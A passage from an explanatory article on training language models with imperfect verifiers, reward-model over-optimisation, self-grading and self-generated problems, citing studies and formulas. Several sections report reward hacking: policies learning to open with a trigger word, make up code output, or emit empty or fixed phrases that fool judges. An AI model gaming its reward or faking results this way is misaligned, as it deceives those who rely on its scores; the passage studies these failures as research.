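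A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. Depending on the configuration, they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

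Unit tests more often accept wrong answers. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Stricter tests would help but are hard to produce automatically. When a language model wrote the extra tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A proof checker such as Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when one system translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then proved them, only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

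Reward models can score almost any text, but they sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. One mathematics reward model accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Process reward models can identify the step where a solution went wrong, but they may respond to wording more than logic. In one case, 43% of the reward a policy had gained by training against such a model disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's answers.

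Language-model judges need the least human input, but they tend to be lenient. On MATH-500, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept an answer that is just a single colon. A rubric gives the judge criteria to apply, but it introduces new errors if it omits something important. Developers can also use the policy as its own judge, which removes the outside check.

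### Over-optimisation

As a policy learns, it increasingly produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. The reward model scores some of these too highly, and training then favours them. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length even when the extra text isn't useful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

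They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning (RL) updates the policy itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how fast the proxy's errors cancel it. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. In the best-of-n formula with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, true reward rises to 0.75 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 1 when $d = 2$. It falls to 0.75 at $d = 3$ and to zero at $d = 4$, though the proxy score keeps rising.

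For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reaching the peak in this example would take about 150 samples per answer, and returning to zero would take about 24 million, which is impractical. RL has no such practical limit because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. It also uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same value of $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

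Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They found that larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, and that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

An inaccurate reward model doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm.

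Where a reward model's errors fall in the range of answer quality matters more than how many it makes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares scorers that reverse the ranking of the best answers with scorers that reverse the ranking of the worst. A scorer that reverses the best half gives its highest score to an average answer, and a heavily optimised policy will end up producing answers like it. A scorer that reverses the worst half still gives its highest score to the best answer. A reward model can therefore look accurate on ordinary outputs and still be a poor guide for a policy that has started to find excellent ones.

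### Over-optimisation in current systems

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best possible gain grows roughly as

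$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Moving further from the starting policy helps until $K$ is about $\log M$. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best, and the policy risks exploiting errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the useful $K$ but raise the gain by only about 41%.

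Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, strongly support slow growth of this kind. The evidence for the square root specifically is weaker, because for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990) as the predicted curve (0.992). The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples instead of training a policy, so how well the result carries over to RL is uncertain.

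Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in RL also fits these methods.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in GRPO training with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a weaker judge, and every 20 steps both that judge and a stronger one graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a fixed bias in either judge could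 not make one score fall while the other rises.

### How much verifier noise can training tolerate?

Verifier errors that occur at random do surprisingly little harm. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts (its false-positive rate) and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers it rejects (its false-negative rate). A correct answer then earns an average reward of $1 - \rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

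$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, $J$ is 0.6, so correct answers still receive much more reward than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training under such errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model learns more slowly when $J$ is positive but below 1, learns nothing when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is negative. In the paper's programming experiments, false positives did more harm than false negatives. At $J = 0.3$, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

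Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts. Average reward stayed within one point of the noise-free result when they reversed up to 20% of groups, although the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Average reward stayed within about two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

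Reversing individual rollouts lowered scores more than reversing whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score averaged 0.864 for individual reversals and 0.891 for group reversals, compared with 0.900 without noise. One likely reason is the effect on hard problems. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group marks them all as right, and the advantages stay at zero. If each answer has its own 10% chance of reversal, at least one wrong answer is marked as right 57% of the time, and GRPO strongly reinforces it.

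Real verifiers make systematic errors, which a policy can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept its arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

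Random false positives reward different mistakes each time, so the model learns nothing consistent from them. When false positives are systematic, they reward the same trick every time, and the model can learn it even if it is rare at first. A low initial error rate therefore gives little assurance. Exploration adds to this risk, because a policy that tries more varied outputs is more likely to find the verifier's weaknesses along with new solutions. A model that learns to exploit one score may also behave worse elsewhere.

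Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary judges. In one case, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still be fooled during training. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that their rule-based checker had rejected, which raised the policy's best average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned another small model to be a better verifier. It was more accurate on their test set, which contained ordinary answers rather than the strange ones a policy finds during training. The policy learned to fool this verifier and reached only 55.6%.

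Most evidence about noise tolerance comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use one. In one of these studies, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. A model that improves with random rewards will also seem tolerant of noisy ones. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points at 40%.

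### What the remedies cost in exploration

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable, but it most heavily penalises shifts towards solutions that were rare at the start. Raising a solution's probability from 10% to 50% adds about 0.5 to the KL divergence if the other probabilities shrink in proportion, while raising it from 0.1% to 50% adds about 2.8. A strong penalty may therefore keep the rarer solution rare even if it is better. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave some of the model's potential unused. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

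Early stopping is simpler and can work well if developers have a more trustworthy score to monitor. To reduce over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earned a reward. Removing half raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the runs with the full rubric had peaked earlier at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them at the right time would have worked better. Finding that time requires regular grading by the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token.

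When training stops early, the policy misses anything it would have discovered later. This affects rare skills most, because a model may need many successful attempts before it learns one. Randomly removing criteria is better in this respect because training can continue, and in Yang and colleagues' runs, the policy's answers also stayed more varied.

Reward-model ensembles score each answer with several models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes them as a way to estimate uncertainty, since the models tend to disagree about answers unlike their training data. A cautious developer might use the lowest score. Suppose three models rate a familiar answer 0.6 each and an unfamiliar one 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, but the familiar one wins because its lowest score is 0.6 rather than 0.2. This rule therefore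 discourages exploration even when the new answer is good. Ensembles also miss some errors, because their models often make the same ones. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

Rechecking rejected answers has the opposite effect on exploration because it accepts correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Huang and colleagues' version added 25.7% to training time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) instead uses a small language model's rechecks to estimate how often the rules wrongly reject answers, then corrects the training update for that rate. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough for this estimate. However, a lenient second checker could give the policy something new to exploit.

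Retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts restricts exploration least, because the reward model learns about the outputs the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final reward rises by

$$b\, d \log k$$

The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every stage and that the distances add across stages. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same amount, so going from eight stages to sixteen helps no more than going from one to two, but requires eight more rounds of labelling instead of one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. The policy can explore only a limited distance before each new round of labels, and people have to recognise good answers of a kind they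 may not have seen before.

Retraining can also fix only errors someone has found. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject the meaningless phrases that had fooled it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the runs no longer collapsed. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

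## Can a model grade its own work?

Answer keys, tests and human comparisons all cost money, and cost more as problems get harder. If a model could grade its own work, the loop would need only a supply of problems. This might work because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Someone who can't solve a hard Sudoku can still check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. A language model that checks better than it writes could pick out its best answers and train on them.

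### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they could measure. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of the model $f$, and $f[w]$ is the same model with its answers reweighted according to its own verdicts. Researchers need the true answers to measure the gap, but the model never uses them.

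Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right, and when it checks them, it approves 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right and 30 wrong. About 52% of the approved answers are right, a gap of 12 points over the original 40%. If the model approved 80% of both right and wrong answers, the gap would be zero.

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, having each model generate 128 answers per problem and check each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, solved some of the problems but had no gap under nearly all kinds of check. Even for large models, the gains were modest. For Qwen-2 72B, three kinds of check each gave between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and requiring an answer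 to pass all three gave 3.7. With the more reliable checks, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

On factual questions, the gap nearly vanished. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of a set of trivia-style questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know who wrote a book has no separate way to check the name it produced.

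The results were more surprising on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% but gave almost no gain to Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. A check can be easy in principle and still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw mathematics being checked in their pretraining data, but not Sudoku.

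When the researchers repeated the filtering and training on GSM8K, the gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The earlier example suggests why. If the model always grades a given answer the same way, the first round removes every answer it would reject. It would accept all of the 32 right and 30 wrong answers that remain, so a second round would remove nothing. Pass@k also fell at large k, perhaps because the model graded some rare correct answers as wrong and filtered them out.

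### Making hidden knowledge easier to reach

Self-grading can't give a model information that it lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still make the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. Their theory takes the simplest possible self-made reward, which is the log-probability of a complete answer under the base model:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

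In this theory, sharpening means training the model to give its most likely complete answer nearly every time. That answer can be hard to find, and choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding) can miss it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with token A and then split evenly among ten continuations, while 40% begin with B and always continue the same way. The most likely answer begins with B and has a probability of 0.4, but greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with a probability of only 0.06.

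The cost of sharpening depends on how often the base model already produces its favourite answer $y^\star$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the model gives its favourite answer 10% of the time on every problem, the coefficient is 10. If the favourite has a probability of one in a million on just one problem in a hundred, the coefficient rises to about 10,000. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs at least on the order of

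$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1 + \log(C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon)\big)}$$

samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the learner has to choose between and $\epsilon$ is the share of problems on which it may fail. Filtering and fine-tuning come close to this limit.

Huang and colleagues also show that active exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage. They add an exploration bonus to the training objective and analyse a simple class of models with $d$ parameters. For some of these models, filtering needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with $d$, while exploration needs only a polynomial number. But the target is still the answer the base model scores highest, and exploration only finds it with fewer samples, whether or not it is correct.

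For long solutions, sampling the model's single top-rated response is impractical. If a response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the model produces that exact text about once in 140 billion attempts. Huang and colleagues expect coverage to be better in practice, and they cite research in which repeated sampling often finds good answers. But that research shows only that some correct answer turns up, which is much easier than producing one exact text.

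In their experiments, the researchers sampled 50 answers per problem from Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and trained it on the most likely one. Compared with greedy decoding, accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat optimistic. When the researchers selected answers without training the model, choosing the most likely answer sometimes favoured short ones that skipped the reasoning. Choosing the most common final answer generally produced larger gains.

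### How a model can reward itself

The most direct method is to ask the model to judge its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) used these judgments as rewards over several rounds of training. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li et al., 2026) uses them directly in reinforcement learning. Its method raised average accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%, and was applied to models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

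Pang and colleagues present evidence that judging is easier than writing, but it is weaker than it looks. They asked three models to write sentences using given words, then to judge whether each sentence met that requirement.

| Model size | Sentences that succeeded | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts from always giving the commoner one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
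| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

They compare the second column with the third and conclude that evaluation is easier at every size. But a verdict has only two possible values. A judge that rejected every answer from the smallest model would be right 73% of the time (last column), and only the largest model does better than a judge that always gives the same verdict. Song and colleagues' gap is a better measure because it depends on whether the verdicts separate good answers from bad ones.

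A model's verdicts can also train a separate reward model, which then scores the policy's answers. The reward model can label new pairs of answers and retrain on the labels it is most confident about. Neither stage uses outside judgment, so an early preference for long answers, for example, carries over into the training labels.

Majority voting provides a reward without requiring the model to judge its answers. TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples many responses to a problem, treats the most common final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each response with that answer. Other methods reward confidence, for example by giving higher scores to answers with low entropy.

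*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) calls rewards intrinsic when they come entirely from the model's own outputs and probabilities. Intrinsic rewards are either ensemble-based, using agreement between rollouts, or certainty-based, using the model's confidence. External rewards also need no human labels, but they come from outside the model. Some use ordinary text, for instance by rewarding a model for predicting how a real document continues. Others use a procedure such as running a program or checking a proof.

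### The odds of the majority answer

He and colleagues derive what majority voting does to a single problem. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the rollouts, fully optimising the reward for one round, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, changes that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 0.50 becomes 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. A single gradient step makes only part of this change, so real training is slower.

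The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on the problem rises from 50% to 95% in three rounds, but if it is wrong, accuracy that starts at 30% falls below 3%. A theorem by He and colleagues shows that as long as the majority answer stays the same and training keeps raising its share, the model converges to always giving the answer that was most common at the start. They make a similar argument for certainty-based rewards.

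On this account, a model's accuracy on its training problems cannot exceed what majority voting already achieved. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, perfect sharpening towards the majority of 16 answers would have gained about six points, while GRPO with a verifier gained more than nine.

To test the theory, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a certainty-based reward. For 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's greedy-decoded answer was correct. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

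Training on one problem can also change a model's answers to others. The researchers trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. This may not be a way past the ceiling, because the same two test problems had improved in the first experiment. The model already tended to give its correct answers to them the highest scores, so any general increase in confidence might have fixed them.

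### Rise and fall

On larger datasets, self-graded training starts well and then fails. He et al. trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. Training with majority voting at first matched training on the true answers, and at times exceeded it. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four settings, including the temperature and the number of rollouts, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. The most stable combination they found lasted about 1,000 steps.

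They compared five intrinsic rewards, which failed in different ways.

| Reward | What scores highly | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
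| Token-level entropy | A low average entropy per token | Repetition |

Rewarding a model for the total probability it assigns to its own answer favours very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on length, but the model can then raise its average by padding an answer with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

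### Why do separate problems end in one answer?

The theorem can't fully explain this collapse. If the model's answers to each problem moved towards the majority answer for that problem, accuracy would level off at the starting accuracy of majority voting, but it can fall almost to zero.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on three sets of problems. On two of them, majority voting matched the best results of training with true answers. On the third, the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earned a perfect reward because all the rollouts for each problem agreed.

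Training by majority voting can collapse when the set of problems is larger. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of it on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. In one test, they used 32 problems chosen because the majority was wrong on almost all of them, and scores on other benchmarks still improved. The model can't have learned correct answers from those labels, so it probably learned something more superficial, such as how to lay out an answer.

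Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small set of problems is safe because the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time. All the rollouts in a group then get the same reward, so training stops on its own. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still vary.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, develops this into a mathematical theory. Imagine $N$ problems with two possible answers each, where the logit $z_i$ describes which answer the model prefers on problem $i$. Some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter pushes all the answers the same way. On average, the logits change at the rate

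$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $F$ is the push that majority voting gives a single problem, $\langle F \rangle$ is its average over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter. The first term moves each problem towards its own majority answer. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because the model practises each problem less often. The second term drags all the problems together and doesn't shrink.

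If half the problems favour each answer, the shared pushes cancel. Random sampling soon upsets the balance slightly. With three rollouts per problem, a problem amplifies such a tilt while the probability of either answer is between 21% and 79%, and resists it once the model is more certain. Whether the run collapses depends on which happens first. If the problems settle quickly, they keep their separate answers. If there are too many of them, the tilt has time to grow until it flips the minority. The critical number is roughly

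$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $F(a)$ is the push at the model's initial confidence, and $F^*$ is the largest value the push can reach. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. The similarity to He and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence, since Ding chose the value of $\lambda$, and doubling it would cut the threshold to about a fifth.

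Ding's best evidence for the mechanism comes from a small neural network trained to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed when Ding changed its output so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, and it collapsed again when Ding added such a parameter back. Ding also tried to predict which runs would collapse by training the network briefly on true answers and measuring its properties just before self-graded training began. A forecast based on those measurements was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the earlier results.

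Stopping a model from giving the same answer to every problem may also not be enough. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

### Where self-grading needs an outside anchor

Self-grading works best on a small set of problems that the user wants solved now. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on the 40 problems of a school mathematics competition, without their answers, became more accurate and stayed so. Shafayat and colleagues found that models trained this way did only slightly better than a majority vote among the original model's answers. Most of the benefit is that the trained model can give in one attempt an answer that previously required a vote.

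In longer training, a small set of problems with known answers can help determine when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers. Accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on other tests. The reward can't be used to find this peak because it rises both before and after it.

They also took the base model's majority answers once and used them as fixed labels. Training was then much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Fixed labels differ from problem to problem, so the model can no longer earn a perfect reward by repeating one answer. The labels are still only as accurate as the base model's votes.

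Training on the one-third of problems with the strongest initial agreement also delayed the collapse, and it didn't require knowing the correct answers. This fits Ding's theory, in which the shared push has less effect on problems where the model is already confident.

He et al. propose using collapse to choose a base model. Their "model collapse step" is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the self-made rewards match the true ones. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with true answers. This definition compares each reward with the true one, which contradicts their claim that the test needs no true answers. The evidence is also thin, because in the fast version of the test three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted more than 100. The test may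 therefore only separate weak models from strong ones.

Their most hopeful result comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions and was then prompted to check its own arithmetic. Using these checks as the reward worked much better than rewarding confidence. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy found weaknesses in the checker, but then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80%. Its base version learned with one of the two checking prompts they tried but not the other.

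He and colleagues present this as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on the model. But the model still had to apply those rules, and it made many mistakes. On Countdown, a few lines of code could check every solution perfectly, so a developer wouldn't need the model's verdict. Self-checking would be more useful where no such program exists, but it is also harder to tell there whether the model is checking well. A small labelled sample can reveal that the verdicts have become unreliable. But if the model is confidently wrong about a fact, only an outside source can supply the right answer.

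## Can a model set its own problems?

Even a model that graded its own answers perfectly would need problems to answer, and a fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves. The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong, so it learns less and less from problems it has mastered, and almost nothing from problems that are far too hard.

Choosing problems is a kind of exploration. It resembles choosing between slot machines, except that the reward is what the model learns, and a problem stops being useful once the model has practiced it enough. The most useful problems are at the limit of the model's current ability, which keeps changing. Several research groups have tried to keep up with this change by training a model to write problems as well as solve them.

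### A round of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role. Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and gives it the input [3, 4, 6]. A code executor, software that runs other programs, then checks the proposal. It rejects programs that crash or use certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, as they would if the program picked a random number. This program passes, and the executor records its output, 52.

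The solver sees only part of the problem, and there are three versions:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and has to predict 52.
- In abduction, it sees the program and 52 and has to find an input that produces it. The answer [4, 6] is as good as the original, because the executor simply runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The executor also tests this program on examples the solver has not seen.

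The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, $\bar r$, over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, the reward is 0.125 for a problem that the solver gets right seven times, 0.875 for one that it gets right once, and zero for one that it never gets right. The highest reward therefore goes to problems that are almost impossible, although Zhao and colleagues describe the scheme as favouring moderate difficulty. On average, very hard problems are favoured a little less than this suggests, because the solver often fails all eight attempts. If the solver's true success rate is $p$, the expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 26%.

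A single update trains the model on both roles. In the next round, the proposer's prompt includes a few earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different.

The researchers began with pretrained models and one example problem, a program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers only to training problems, not to the human text and code used in pretraining. Each score below is the average of a coding score and a mathematics score.

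| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 19.2% |

Absolute Zero's 7B coder model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best competing 7B model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But the competitor started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, and from that starting point Absolute Zero scored about 46.8%, below the competitor's 48.6%.

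Practice on small programs still raised the general model's mathematics average by a striking 10.9 points. Some of that gain may come from better layout of answers, which accounted for much of the improvement in the feature experiments by Du and colleagues. The gain on Llama was much smaller, and the Llama model occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

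Absolute Zero depends on an executor that can work out the answer to any valid problem. Nothing comparable exists for problems in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the solver's majority vote as the answer.

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, one as proposer and one as solver, and trains them in turn. The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it several times, and $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The proposer's reward is

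$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1.0 if 8 of 16 answers agree ($p$ = 0.5) and 0.25 if 14 of 16 agree ($p$ = 0.875). R-Zero also lowers the reward for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions where about half its answers agreed, using its own majority answer as the label.

Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning without any problems or labels from people. They also report that Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three iterations.

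The weakness of this reward is that answers can disagree for more than one reason. Take the question "A farmer has 20 metres of fence. What is the area of the field?" If eight answers are 25 square metres, based on a square field, and the others are based on various other shapes, the question earns the full reward. The solver is then trained to treat 25 as correct, although the question has no single answer.

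Even fair questions can be mislabelled. The reward pushes the proposer towards questions on which the solver is least sure, where a majority vote is also least reliable. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the majority labels were correct in the first iteration, and the share fell as the questions became harder.

### How the problems lose variety

R-Zero's gains almost disappeared when other researchers ran it for longer. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three iterations, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

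Li and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to a similar one from an earlier iteration. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even while R-Zero's repetition penalty was falling. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier batches. It also compares wording, so it can miss questions that share few words but need the same calculation. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits there are among ten rabbits and chickens with 28 legs in total, and another how many cars there are among ten cars and motorbikes with 28 wheels in total.

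R-Diverse therefore compares solution methods. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names, and a second model turns the function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions get similar lists. A memory bank keeps the lists from all earlier iterations. The proposer pays a penalty based on the new question's highest similarity to any stored question, $P_{\max}$, and its average similarity to all of them, $P_{\text{mean}}$:

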